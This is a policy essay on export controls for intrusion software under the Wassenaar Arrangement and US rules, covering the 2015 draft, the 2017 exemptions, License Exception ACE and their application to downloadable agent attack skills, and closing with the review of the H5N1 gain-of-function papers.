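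The push for the new controls followed the Arab uprisings of 2011, when archives from the fallen governments showed that Western companies had sold them surveillance technology. *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce* (Anderson, 2015), a joint submission by the researcher Collin Anderson, Human Rights Watch and four other organisations, describes this history. It cites reports that a British firm had offered FinFisher spyware to the Egyptian government, and a French judicial inquiry into the alleged sale of surveillance systems to Libya. Britain and France then proposed the new controls.

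Kevin Wolf, who was in charge of export controls at the US Commerce Department, later told Congress that the intended targets were Hacking Team, FinFisher and Vupen (*Statement of Kevin J. Wolf*, 2016). The first two companies sold spyware along with the systems for running it, while Vupen sold exploits. People involved in the negotiations described a narrower aim to Just Security, which was to restrict systems like FinFisher but not the exploits that researchers share. Both accounts can be true only if the control could cover Vupen's exploits without covering those that researchers share.

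### The definition of "intrusion software"

The definition has two parts, and software must meet both. First, the software must be "specially designed" or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat "protective countermeasures". These countermeasures are techniques for running code safely, such as sandboxing, which confines a program so that it can't reach the rest of the computer.

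The second half concerns what the software does once it is past those protections. It must do at least one of two things:

- **Handle data**, by extracting it from the device or modifying it there.
- **Change the "standard execution path" of a program**, meaning the sequence of steps the program would normally carry out, so that it follows instructions from outside.

Spyware that hides from antivirus software and copies a victim's messages clearly meets the definition, and so does a common kind of proof of concept. To show that a flaw is real without harming anyone, a researcher often makes the vulnerable program open the computer's calculator. The program doesn't normally do this, so the exploit has changed its execution path. Bratus (2015), a comment by a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, argues that the definition therefore covers practically every traditional proof of concept on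 Windows and Linux.

The definition excludes debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy-protection software, programs for tracking lost devices, and hypervisors, which run virtual machines. It does not exclude software used with the device owner's permission.

Seven months before the US draft appeared, Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) argued in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions ... Put Security Research and Defense At Risk* that the definition also described ordinary programming. One of their examples was Detours, a Microsoft library that intercepts the functions of other programs. Developers use it to patch and monitor software, and malware authors use it too. Another was BlackICE, an early personal firewall that installed itself by altering the execution path of Windows. They argued that the exclusions, which name whole products, don't solve this because the definition describes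 operations that occur inside many different products.

Some of these examples depend on a broad reading. A company could argue that it designed a patching tool to repair software and that getting around a protection was incidental. But it would need a lawyer to make that argument, and the answer could differ between countries.

### What needed a licence

Intrusion software itself was not on the control list. According to Wolf, the negotiators left it out because anyone with an infected computer could become an unwitting exporter, for example by forwarding an email. Bratus and colleagues understood the omission as an attempt to let researchers exchange samples of malware. The list instead covered three kinds of related items:

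- **Systems and equipment** specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software (entry 4.A.5).
- **Software** specially designed for the same four functions (4.D.4).
- **"Technology" for developing intrusion software** (4.E.1.c). In export law, this term means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product.

In a system like FinFisher, the program on the victim's phone is intrusion software, which is not itself controlled. Licences are required for the console that the police use to control it and for the technical information needed to develop intrusion software.

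The division works well for a large commercial spyware system but less well for smaller tools. Just Security asked whether a single line of code that installs a hidden program would count as a delivery system. Bratus and colleagues raised the case of automatic exploit generation, in which a program looks for flaws and writes exploits for those it can. Each exploit proves that a flaw is dangerous, so developers know to fix it first, but the program is also literally software for generating intrusion software.

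"Specially designed" in the Wassenaar entries and "designed or adapted primarily" in the Budapest Convention both refer to what a tool was designed for. The Convention covers tools designed for committing an offence, while the Wassenaar entries cover tools designed for a technical function, such as delivering software that defeats a protection. A penetration-testing product can therefore fall outside the Convention because its purpose is lawful and still need an export licence because of its function. An official can check a function more easily than a purpose, but testers' and attackers' tools often have the same functions.

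A broad list is more tolerable in export law than in criminal law, because listing an item doesn't ban it. The effect of the 2013 wording on security work depended on how easily each country granted licences and what exceptions it made.

### The US draft of May 2015

The United States normally adopts Wassenaar changes as final rules without asking for comments. Wolf told Congress that this time, officials writing the regulation began to worry that the technology entry would damage the country's own cyber defences. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, therefore published a draft, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), on 20 May 2015 and gave the public 60 days to respond.

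The 2015 proposal required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. The only exception was for certain exports involving governments, such as those made on behalf of the US government. The proposal explicitly covered penetration-testing products that use intrusion software to find weaknesses, and "proprietary research" on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Applicants had to describe how their products worked, and the Bureau of Industry and Security could ask for the source code that implemented the controlled functions.

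The Bureau would look favourably on applications to export to most foreign subsidiaries of US companies, to established business partners in certain friendly countries, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. It would review other applications case by case, considering national security and human rights. Under the draft, a product's design would determine whether its exporter had to apply for a licence, and the Bureau would then decide mainly by considering who would use the product and for what purpose.

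As an exception, the Bureau would by default refuse a licence for any product that had or supported "rootkit" or "zero-day exploit" capabilities. A rootkit is software that hides deep inside a computer's operating system, and a zero-day exploit usually means an exploit for a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about or hasn't fixed. The Bureau explained in its FAQ, which Bratus reprinted in his comment, that such a product was "presumed to be offensive by design".

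Bratus objected that neither "rootkit" nor "zero-day" had a fixed meaning. Antivirus programs use some of the same techniques as rootkits to monitor other software. Whether an exploit is a zero-day depends on who already knows about the flaw, so the same code can stop being one overnight. Anderson and his co-signatories noted that researchers often disclose a flaw by releasing an add-on module for a penetration-testing framework. The framework's maker can't rule out that someone will write a zero-day module for it, so a product that accepts modules might always "support" zero-day exploits.

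### An ordinary exploit report under the draft

Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a German company's router and sends the company a private report. The Bureau's answers suggest that the draft would have treated some parts of her report differently from others.

| What she sends | Would she need a licence? |
| --- | --- |
| A description of the flaw and its cause | No |
| Exploit code that proves the flaw is real | No, because intrusion software isn't on the list |
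| An explanation of how to make the exploit work reliably despite the router's protections | Possibly, if the company intends to keep it private |
| A program she wrote to generate variations of the exploit | Probably, if she designed it specially for that |

A manufacturer may need the researcher's explanation of an exploit more than the code. Bratus says manufacturers give low priority to flaws that modern protections already block, so they need to know whether an exploit works reliably. Without an explanation of the underlying method, they may also release a patch that stops the researcher's example but not similar attacks.

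Anderson and his co-signatories doubted that controlling the explanation would achieve much. A skilled buyer can usually work out an exploit's method from its code, which the researcher could export freely. The licence would therefore have slowed researchers who wanted to help, without much affecting a spyware company with its own experts.

The boundary between exempt code and controlled explanation was also unclear. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, noted that the Bureau had exempted exploit code in one answer but listed information on preparing an exploit for delivery as controlled in another. A working proof of concept may contain that information.

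The researcher could have avoided the problem by publishing everything, because US export rules don't cover published information, or information sent to a company on the understanding that it will become public. But under the draft, she might have needed a licence to tell the manufacturer privately how to exploit the router, with no plan to publish. Some flaws are better kept private for a long time, such as those in industrial equipment that its owners can't easily patch.

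British criminal law takes the opposite approach, since prosecutors' guidance is more lenient towards circulation to a closed, vetted list than towards open posting. Under the US draft, a skill author could presumably have posted an attack skill on a public registry without a licence, however dangerous it was, but might have needed one to send a private copy to a colleague abroad.

### The objections

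The Commerce Department received more than 260 comments, and Wolf described nearly all of them as negative. Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) later put the number at almost 300. Many critics supported restrictions on spyware sales but objected to the draft's scope.

Critics often complained that the rule would cover defensive products. A malware sandbox runs a captured sample in isolation and communicates with it to learn what it does, so the sandbox arguably counts as software "specially designed" to communicate with intrusion software. Bratus also mentioned a Cisco tool that recovered victims' files by exploiting a flaw in ransomware, which made the tool an exploit by any technical definition.

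The Bureau replied that antivirus programs and automatic updaters fell outside the rule, and that penetration-testing products were the only defensive products it knew to be covered. Its answer was fairly convincing for antivirus, because the definition names antivirus as a monitoring tool, but less so for sandboxes, which are designed to communicate with malware.

Other objections concerned delay. Iván Arce, a co-founder of Core Security, gave Bratus the example of a US company whose foreign subsidiary wants to check 3,000 devices for a newly disclosed flaw. The head office has a tool that can do this but needs a licence to send it. Arce thought this could take from days to several weeks, during which attackers could be exploiting the flaw. In the draft, the Bureau did promise to review applications for many subsidiaries favourably, and it expected to issue broad licences that might have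 covered such a company in advance. But it hadn't set out the terms of those licences, so companies couldn't rely on them.

Universities faced a further problem because, under US export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export. Many of Bratus's graduate students were foreign nationals, and companies often gave his group access to equipment only under confidentiality agreements. Work under such an agreement can't rely on the exemption for publication. The exemption also didn't cover most paid training courses held alongside security conferences, because instructors don't usually publish their materials.

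EFF's *Comments of the Electronic Frontier Foundation on the Wassenaar Arrangement* (2015) argued that the rule would violate the US Constitution. It said that requiring a licence to share research was a prior restraint on speech. It also said that a rule with criminal penalties must be clear to an ordinary person, and that even security experts had needed 32 official answers to understand this one. No court tested these arguments, because the draft never took effect.

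For the same reason, nobody can check the commenters' predictions. Most came from people with a stake in the outcome, who had reason to describe the worst case. Still, they explained in detail how the harm would occur, and the Commerce Department already had a similar concern about the technology entry before it read their comments. Both points make the concern about exploit reports more credible than the number of opposing comments alone would.

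### Proposals for a narrower control

Bratus and colleagues wanted to replace "intrusion software" with "exfiltration software", meaning roughly software designed to send out data it did not create without informed permission from the user or administrator. This definition would still cover spyware, which has to send out the data it collects, but not a proof of concept that opens a calculator. It would probably also exempt most of what Vupen sold, because an exploit can open the way for spyware without sending out any data itself. Accounts of the negotiators' aims differ, and whether this exemption is a flaw depends on which account is right.

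Anderson and the human-rights groups thought that no technical definition would work on its own. Emails leaked from Hacking Team in July 2015 showed that exploit sellers had sent the company much the same information that appears in a report of a serious vulnerability. Because the difference lay in the contract and the buyer, Anderson and the groups proposed limiting the technology entry to transfers for governments, the military or law enforcement.

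They would also have exempted mass-market software and made broad licences available for defensive use by private organisations. For the remaining products, applicants would have disclosed their advertising and sales material, because companies market spyware to police forces very differently from how they market testing tools to businesses. Germany's Constitutional Court had suggested similar outward evidence of purpose in 2009.

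These groups wanted a stricter rule than the Bureau did in one respect. They opposed favourable treatment for allied governments because allies can also misuse spyware. They also wanted the Bureau to presume refusal for any buyer with a record of human-rights abuses. They would have dropped the special treatment of rootkits and zero-day exploits.

Their approach has difficulties too, some of which they acknowledged. The category "government" can leave out a telecoms company that runs surveillance for a state, and it can include the government teams in many countries that receive vulnerability reports and help get flaws fixed. The groups concluded that officials would have to consider both the buyer and the intended use. That requires honest answers from exporters, and the groups themselves complained that spyware companies had ignored reports of abuse. But the approach would at least have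 moved most of the paperwork from researchers to companies selling to governments.

### Evidence of a chilling effect

The best-documented case comes from Japan, where the control was already in force. Pwn2Own is a contest in which researchers win prizes for breaking into phones, browsers and other products. Hewlett-Packard's Zero Day Initiative sponsored it, bought the exploits and immediately passed the details to the affected manufacturers. In September 2015 the organiser, Dragos Ruiu, announced that HP would not take part in the mobile contest in Tokyo that November. In *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12): PWN2OWN Mobile first casualty of Wassenaar* (Ruiu, 2015), he called the contest the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new wording.

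In a statement quoted in SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*, HP confirmed that it withdrew because of the difficulty of getting import and export licences in real time. *Pwn2Own loses HP as its sponsor amid new cyberweapon restrictions* (Goodin, 2015) reports Ruiu's claim that HP's lawyers had spent more than $1 million researching the rules. HP's Jewel Timpe would not confirm that figure to Threatpost, so the cost is less certain than the withdrawal.

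The damage was also limited, since the lost work was HP's participation in one contest. Ruiu planned to hold a smaller contest without HP and hand the flaws directly to manufacturers' representatives in Japan, which would avoid an export. HP expected to return for the next contest in Vancouver, and both Timpe and Ruiu said that Canada's version of the control was clearer than Japan's. The same international wording therefore had different effects in the two countries.

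A British case from the same summer is harder to interpret. Grant Willcox, an undergraduate at Northumbria University, published a dissertation on getting past a Microsoft security tool but left out his exploits. The Register's *Export control laws force student to censor infosec research* (2015) quotes him blaming both the Wassenaar Arrangement and the university's ethics board. The board stopped him from publishing the exploits because it feared someone might use them to attack a company. Threatpost noted that open publication wouldn't have broken the export rules, and Willcox thought the board might have refused even without them.

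The export control probably did affect what he could do privately. He believed he needed a licence to show the exploits to experts abroad, and chose to keep them private until he could get legal advice. He asked the British tax authority, which referred him to another department. The British government later published guidance on intrusion software, but according to iTnews' *Infosec pros hit back over new UK software export controls*, the guidance wasn't legally binding and advised exporters to consult a lawyer, which few undergraduates can afford.

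The main evidence against a widespread chilling effect comes from the State Department. Van Diepen (2016), in *Statement of Vann H. Van Diepen*, told Congress that most other Wassenaar members had applied the control for over a year "without apparent controversy". This carries some weight, since a rule that regularly blocked exploit reports should have produced more public cases than it did. But the department was defending a control it had negotiated, and HP had pulled out of the Tokyo contest four months earlier. The US draft was also stricter than the Wassenaar text, which exempts mass-market software, so other countries' experience may be a poor guide to what the draft would have done.

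Quiet compliance would leave little trace. *Adding exploits to Wassenaar was a mistake if you care about security* (2015), a post on a security researcher's blog, raised a widely circulated kind of objection, arguing that the government's power over research "need not be exercised" to discourage it. That is plausible, but an effect that requires no enforcement is hard to disprove.

There is less evidence on whether the control deterred the companies it targeted. Soon after the 2013 agreement, Vupen announced that it would sell exploits only to approved government agencies in approved countries, as Just Security reported at the time. That looks like an early success, though approved agencies could still abuse the exploits. In November 2014, Vupen said it was closing its French operations and moving to Singapore, which isn't a Wassenaar member. If the control was the reason, it pushed one of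 its three named targets beyond its own reach.

### The decision to renegotiate

By January 2016, the US government had largely given up defending the draft. Wolf told Congress that the only certainty was that his department would not adopt it as written, and Van Diepen conceded that it had "missed the mark". Ann Ganzer, a State Department official, questioned the international agreement itself. Nextgov's *Wassenaar Arrangement could get a redo over cyber* (2016) quotes her as saying that, with the information she now had, "clearly we would have negotiated differently".

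More than a hundred members of Congress had also asked the White House to intervene. Representative Jim Langevin argued that better US drafting couldn't fix the problem. Alston & Bird's *Administration to Seek to Renegotiate Controversial Cybersecurity Export Control* quotes him as saying there was "simply no way to interpret the plain language" without covering many important security products.

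On 1 March 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote to industry groups that the United States had proposed removing the entry on technology for developing intrusion software. Hall (2016) notes in *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software* that all 41 members would have to agree, and that Pritzker said she couldn't predict whether they would.

Removing that entry would have lifted the controls on the explanation in the Boston researcher's report, and also on similar information sent by an exploit seller to a spyware company. The entries on delivery systems and software would have stayed in place and continued to affect penetration-testing products. The members did not accept the full removal and agreed on exemptions in 2017 instead.

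## The 2017 amendments and the US end-use test that followed

At the Wassenaar members' annual meeting in Vienna in December 2016, the US delegation asked for a narrower control and got one change of wording. A year later, it won written exemptions for people who report and fix flaws. The United States then took almost four years to issue its own rule, which depends heavily on who receives a tool and whether the target system's owner has agreed to its use.

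### Why the 2016 talks failed

The American proposal to delete the entry on technology for developing intrusion software needed the consent of all 41 members, more than half of which belonged to the European Union. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity industry remains concerned over Wassenaar Arrangement* mentions observers who blamed the EU's dual-use regulation for the proposal's failure. Their explanation is plausible. Katie Moussouris, one of two outside technical experts at the talks, wrote in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* that every member except the United States had already put the 2013 controls into national rules. Deleting the entry would therefore have required 40 governments to undo a rule they already applied.

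The members did agree to change the entries on systems and software, which had covered tools for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software. The new wording is "generation, command and control, or delivery". The US government later dated this change to December 2017, as does Hinck's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (2018). But the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017), the official record of the 2016 amendments, lists both entries as amended, and the Arrangement's slides from July 2017, *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016*, show the old and new wording.

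"Command and control" means directing software that someone has planted on another machine. Malware sandboxes communicate with malware but don't direct attacks, so the change removed most of the argument for treating them as controlled. It helped penetration testers much less, because their products often direct planted software. In the July 2017 slides, a British official's section lists penetration-testing software as an example of a controlled item, next to spyware for police forces.

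### The exemptions of December 2017

The delegation tried again in 2017, and the resulting amendments kept the technology entries but exempted two activities. *Vulnerability disclosure* means identifying, reporting or analysing a flaw with the people or organisations responsible for getting it fixed, in order to fix it. *Cyber incident response* means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it. A router manufacturer's security team qualifies as a recipient, but a fellow researcher who is merely curious does not.

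Until then, the entries described what an item was designed to do. The exemptions added an end-user test (is the recipient responsible for the repair?) and an end-use test (is repair the purpose?). The members also added a note that governments may still check whether someone relying on an exemption qualifies for it.

The July slides had already listed "bug bounty reports" (flaw reports that companies pay for) as uncontrolled. So in Britain, one of the two countries that had proposed the controls, the exemption may only have confirmed what officials already thought. It was still useful, because researchers can rely more confidently on the text of a rule than on a slide.

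Moussouris gave the example of defenders who share control software and technical analysis across borders while they shut down a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Grooten (2017), in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*, welcomed her news on behalf of the many individuals and small companies who do this work. However, the exemptions apply only to the technology entries, so they cover the analysis of a botnet's control software but not a copy of the software.

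The software entry got a different note, which exempts some programs that deliver updates. An automatic updater sends code to other people's machines and changes how they behave, which could look like delivering intrusion software. An updater is exempt if it works only with the permission of the receiving system's owner or administrator and doesn't leave behind intrusion software or a tool for controlling it.

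The definition of intrusion software stayed the same. Hinck pointed out that legitimate security tools used for neither disclosure nor incident response could therefore still need a licence.

### License Exception ACE

The Bureau of Industry and Security added the amended controls to US rules in October 2021. They took effect in March 2022, and the Bureau revised them that May. Controlled items need a licence for every destination except Canada, unless an exception applies. The main exception is License Exception ACE. The official online text, eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, shows it in force in August 2026.

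Many security tools don't need the license exception ACE because the controls don't cover them. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022), these include network scanners, programs that find flaws without exploiting them, and testing tools that aren't designed to avoid detection. Exploits themselves also remain off the control list. An exporter whose item is on the list has to answer four questions before using ACE.

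1. **Where is it going?** ACE doesn't cover the most heavily restricted countries, which were Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria when Soliman, De and Nadadur (2022), in *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule*, described the exception.
2. **Is the recipient a government end user in Country Group D?** This group of nearly 40 countries includes China, Israel and Saudi Arabia. If so, ACE is unavailable, apart from narrow allowances for sharing evidence with police and helping national incident-response teams in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan.
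3. **Is the recipient anyone else in a Group D country that the US lists for national-security reasons or an arms embargo?** China is one. ACE then covers sales to US subsidiaries, financial companies, insurers and medical institutions, and transfers for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.
4. **Does the exporter know, or have "reason to know", that someone will use the item without permission?** This means affecting information or a computer system without authorisation from its owner, operator or administrator. If so, ACE is unavailable whoever the recipient is.

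The broad definition of a government end user includes anyone acting on a government's behalf, state research institutes, and utilities or airports in which a government controls at least 25% of the voting shares. In one of the Bureau's examples, an American incident responder can train the defenders of a partner company in a restricted country without a licence, but needs one if a few local officials and their consultants are invited.

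The exception restricts universities less than the 2015 draft would have. In most cases, it lets them share controlled technology with foreign students and staff in the United States. It does not cover nationals of the most heavily restricted countries or people acting for Group D governments.

The first three questions concern the recipient's country and type, which an exporter can usually establish from public records. The last depends on whether the system's owner has given permission, which is much harder to check.

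### A flaw reported to a foreign manufacturer

The researcher in Boston who wanted to send a private report to a German router company could do so more easily than under the 2015 draft.

| What she sends | Licence under the 2015 draft? | Licence since 2022? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A description of the flaw | No | No |
| Exploit code that proves the flaw is real | No | No |
| An explanation of how to make the exploit reliable | Possibly | No, because the disclosure exemption covers it |
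| A program that generates variations of the exploit | Probably | No, because ACE covers it, unless she has reason to know of unauthorised use |

The explanation and the program can both be sent without a licence, but for different reasons, and the difference matters in other countries. Suppose the manufacturer is a Chinese telecoms company in which the state holds 30% of the voting shares. She would need a licence for the program, but she could still send the explanation without one, because the exemption removes it from the control list and she doesn't need to rely on ACE. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) confirms that the exemption applies to every type of recipient. However, the Bureau's FAQ states without qualification that exports to Group D governments need a licence even for vulnerability disclosure, so someone who read only that answer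 might hold back the explanation too.

Four members of Congress had also pointed out in 2015 that researchers often report flaws to a company's general security address without knowing the readers' identities or nationalities. The exemption mostly solves this problem because it depends on whether the organisation is responsible for fixing the flaw.

Some companies wanted the exemptions to cover researchers' routine exchanges that aren't tied to a particular repair. The Bureau of Industry and Security refused, saying much of what they described, such as attackers' tactics and the names of vulnerable products, was never controlled. When information is controlled, ACE still lets a researcher send it to private-sector colleagues in most countries.

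### A testing tool sold to a bank

Suppose an American company wants to sell a commercial bank in China a product that launches exploits while hiding from monitoring software. ACE doesn't exclude China altogether. The definition of a government end user leaves out providers of banking services, so even a state-owned commercial bank seems not to count as one, although the regulations list central banks as sensitive government users. Banks are also among the favoured private recipients. If the seller has no reason to expect unauthorised use, the sale needs no licence.

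Selling the same tool to a software company would require a licence unless the sale was for disclosure or incident response. A general wish to improve the customer's security isn't enough, according to the FAQ. The Bureau is treating the buyer's industry as a sign of lawful use. Many companies that aren't on the list also have valuable systems to defend and regulators watching them, and a bank's employee can misuse a tool as easily as anyone else's. The advantage is that an exporter can check in a few minutes whether a customer is a bank.

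Testing products often include encryption, which usually puts them under older encryption rules with a separate exception. At first, a seller could have avoided the question about unauthorised use by adding encryption to a product. In May 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap by adding the same question to the encryption exception.

### An attack platform sold to a government agency

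The 2013 controls were aimed at products such as a platform that plants spyware on phones and collects the messages. A seller could not use ACE to supply that platform to a Saudi intelligence agency, because the agency is a government end user in Group D. A private Saudi company could buy it without a licence, provided the seller had no reason to expect unauthorised use. If the company were buying for the agency, it would also count as a government end user, but the seller would have to find out that it was doing so.

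The rule is less clear for sales to police forces outside Group D. The buyer's country and type don't trigger a licence requirement, but police use such platforms on phones whose owners haven't agreed, and the text of ACE makes no exception for a search with a warrant. On a literal reading, the seller knows that the use will be unauthorised and must apply for a licence even when the buyer is a friendly democracy. Human-rights groups had asked in 2015 that allied governments get no favourable treatment, and on this reading they largely got what they asked for. The Bureau's published answers don't address the point, and they discuss defence and intelligence buyers only in Group D countries.

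Officials can still approve a sale that needs a licence. Much depends on what counts as "reason to know". Soliman and colleagues warn that the Bureau interprets it broadly and can infer it from the circumstances of a sale, even if the exporter wasn't aware of the planned use. When companies asked for guidance on when they would have reason to know of unauthorised surveillance, the Bureau referred them to its general advice on knowing one's customer and declined to write anything more specific.

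Like the US end-use test, Britain's offence of supplying a hacking tool while believing that it is likely to be used for crime depends on the supplier's state of mind, and the two standards are similar. An American exporter in doubt can apply for a licence and get an official answer, but Britain's Computer Misuse Act has no comparable procedure.

### Skills that anyone can download

This applies only to items that are "subject to" the export rules, and published information isn't. Under eCFR's *Published*, as it stood in August 2026, technology or software is published when it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, and posting it on a public website is enough.

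A skill that anyone can download from ClawHub would normally meet this definition. Its author needs no licence and doesn't have to consider ACE, even if the skill contains a program for directing planted malware. The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) cited Metasploit as a tool that the original controls would have covered, but that could be true only of commercial versions. The 2017 slides list open-source penetration-testing software as uncontrolled because it is in the public domain.

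The Bureau answered a question about tools for "jailbreaking" phones, which remove the manufacturer's restrictions. It said a commercially sold program designed to deliver jailbreaking exploits could need a licence, but the export rules wouldn't apply if the same program were publicly available.

The US government has narrowed this exclusion for encryption software, which stays under the rules even when published unless it meets certain conditions, including some on its source code. The Bureau classes commercial testing software designed to crack passwords as an encryption item, so a skill that bundled its own password-cracking program might not qualify for the exclusion as easily as one that only described the method.

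The other exception keeps files for making guns controlled even after someone posts them online, if they are ready to load into a machine that can produce the weapon or its frame. An attack skill is more like such a file than a textbook, because an agent can act on it directly. A similar rule for skills would apply to text that is ready for a machine to carry out, but not to explanations for human readers. That line would be hard to draw, since a SKILL.md file is usually prose that a person can read too. The rule would also revive the Electronic Frontier Foundation's free-speech objection to the 2015 draft.

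### What the rule costs researchers

The Bureau estimated that the new controls would cost exporters a total of $2,520 a year. It expected 170 extra licence applications, each taking 29.6 minutes to fill in, or about 84 hours altogether, and valued that time at $30 an hour. One commenter called this a gross underestimate, and the Bureau replied that nobody had offered a better figure.

The arithmetic is correct, but it covers only the time spent on the form. The larger cost is probably working out whether a form is necessary. The Bureau expected about 1,010 shipments a year of newly listed items to qualify for ACE, and counted their cost as zero because ACE requires no paperwork. If checking the recipient and the likely use took two hours per shipment, at the same $30 an hour, the checks would cost about $60,600, or 24 times the official figure. Two hours seems low, since Akin Gump's *U.S.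 Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls to Combat Malicious Cyber Activities* ranks these rules among the most complicated in the export regulations. The Bureau's estimate was also a forecast, based partly on trade data for other products, so it doesn't show how many people applied or gave up.

Researchers' main remaining complaint was about having to vet the people they work with. One company told the Bureau that having to check each foreign researcher's government ties before discussing a flaw would discourage cooperation with bug hunters abroad. The Bureau agreed that exporters would sometimes have to check, but thought the need to keep these tools from Group D governments justified the burden. The requirement deters informal contact, because someone who answers a stranger's technical question online may have no practical way to learn whether the stranger works for a state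 laboratory.

Still, the Bureau received only 12 comments on the 2021 rule, compared with almost 300 on the 2015 draft. Some critics may have tired of the subject, but the comments also changed in substance. The earlier ones warned that the rule could cripple research, while the later ones mostly asked for clearer definitions and more guidance.

The evidence of a chilling effect elsewhere is weaker. Moussouris told Threatpost in December 2016 that fewer European researchers were taking part in hacking contests such as Pwn2Own. She gave no numbers, and she was campaigning to change the text at the time.

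### Whether the controls restrained Hacking Team

Hacking Team, a Milan company and one of the original targets, is the best-documented case among the spyware sellers. Its exports needed Italian licences, so its history is evidence about the Wassenaar controls as Italy applied them, not about ACE.

Before the EU adopted the controls, the Italian government required Hacking Team, on human rights grounds, to seek approval for each export. Privacy International's *Hacking Team’s Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities* describes how the company used its contacts among senior officials to fight the decision, warning that it could destroy the business. The EU-wide controls took effect in January 2015, and in April the ministry gave Hacking Team a global licence. The licence let the company sell to 46 countries without further approval, including Azerbaijan, Egypt and Kazakhstan, according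 to Help Net Security's *Hacking Team’s global export license revoked*. For about a year, the company therefore had more freedom under the new controls than under Italy's earlier restriction.

The ministry revoked the licence in spring 2016, so sales again needed case-by-case approval. *Italy's Hacking Team has license to sell abroad curbed* (2016) quotes the company's spokesman as expecting approvals for sales outside the EU. The ministry had applied the same control list in opposite ways within about twelve months. An end-use test can be no stricter than the officials who administer it want it to be.

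Hacking Team's business also continued under a new owner, who took over the company in 2019 and formed Memento Labs. In October 2025, Kaspersky (2025), a Russian security company, linked Memento to a spying campaign that had exploited a previously unknown flaw in the Chrome browser. The Record's *Italian-made spyware spotted in breaches of Russian, Belarusian systems* adds that Kaspersky couldn't determine who had ordered the attacks. *Memento Labs’ alleged spyware use in Belarus and Russia unveils growing privacy threats* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2025) reports that Memento's chief executive confirmed that a government customer had been caught using the company's spyware.

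That illustrates a limit of licensing, because officials judge the use before it happens and the customer can later do something else. It doesn't prove that anyone broke an export rule, since the customer may have bought the spyware under a valid licence.

Other sellers moved beyond the reach of the controls. Moussouris told Threatpost that Singapore and the Middle East had become hubs for these companies' field offices, and that for the controls' original targets it was "business as usual". Her second claim is probably too strong, since Hacking Team had to apply for individual approvals after 2016, and sales that officials refused or companies never attempted would not make the news. But there is little public evidence that the controls greatly reduced the trade.

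### Anonymous downloads and the end-use test

An end-use test requires an identifiable transfer to an identifiable recipient. A company selling an attack platform negotiates with its customer for months and learns a great deal about what the customer wants, but someone who posts a public skill learns only that it has been downloaded again.

Without the exclusion for published information, that author couldn't answer any of the four questions in ACE, because they wouldn't know whether a new user was in Ohio or Iran, or was a student or a government ministry. "Reason to know" would raise the same difficulty as "likely" in Britain's Computer Misuse Act, since the author of a popular skill can be almost certain that someone will misuse it without suspecting any particular user.

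American export law avoids the problem by not covering published material. A registry could collect some of the missing information by requiring users to sign in, give their country and employer, and state what they plan to test. But if it then released an attack skill only to approved users who had agreed not to pass it on, the skill might no longer count as published, unless the same text was public elsewhere. In that case, if the skill contained a controlled tool, the registry would have to apply the export rules to every foreign user it approved, which it would not have to do if anyone could download the skill anonymously.

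## How US reviewers identified dual-use research of concern in biology

In 2011, advisers to the US government asked journals to print the conclusions of two bird-flu papers but release the methods only to scientists with a legitimate need, much as a registry might restrict access to an attack skill. The papers explained how to make a flu virus spread through the air between mammals. The advisers changed their minds four months later. During the dispute, the government adopted a procedure in which reviewers consider what harm a piece of research could enable, even when everyone agrees that the scientist means well.

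### The bird-flu papers

H5N1 is a bird-flu virus that sometimes infects people. Scientists had known it to spread only through direct contact, according to *Why Has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014). Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced a form that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers usually use as stand-ins for people. The US government funded both projects, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes Fouchier calling his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

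The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. In November 2011 the board recommended leaving out the experimental details and mutation data that would let someone repeat the work. In the talk *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2012), Patterson, an official of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), called this an "unprecedented recommendation for an unprecedented scenario". The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) reports that the vote was unanimous and that the board also wanted a way to give the omitted details to researchers who needed them.

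In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together flu and public-health experts. They advised against redaction because nobody had a practical way to share the details with scientists around the world while keeping them confidential, and because the methods weren't new, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. Critics complained that the conclusion was predictable because flu researchers had dominated the meeting.

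The argument about knowledgeable scientists is weaker for skills. Redacting a virology method prevents little, because someone who can't reconstruct it probably can't carry out the experiment either. But a user who can't reconstruct a missing hacking step may have an agent that could follow it if it were included.

Both teams revised their papers, and Fouchier clarified that his virus had not been highly lethal to ferrets that caught it through the air. In March the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions, but not as written. NIH's director had also told the board that it lacked the authority to redact papers, so the new evidence doesn't fully explain the reversal. The following month, a new charter removed the board's power to review specific experiments.

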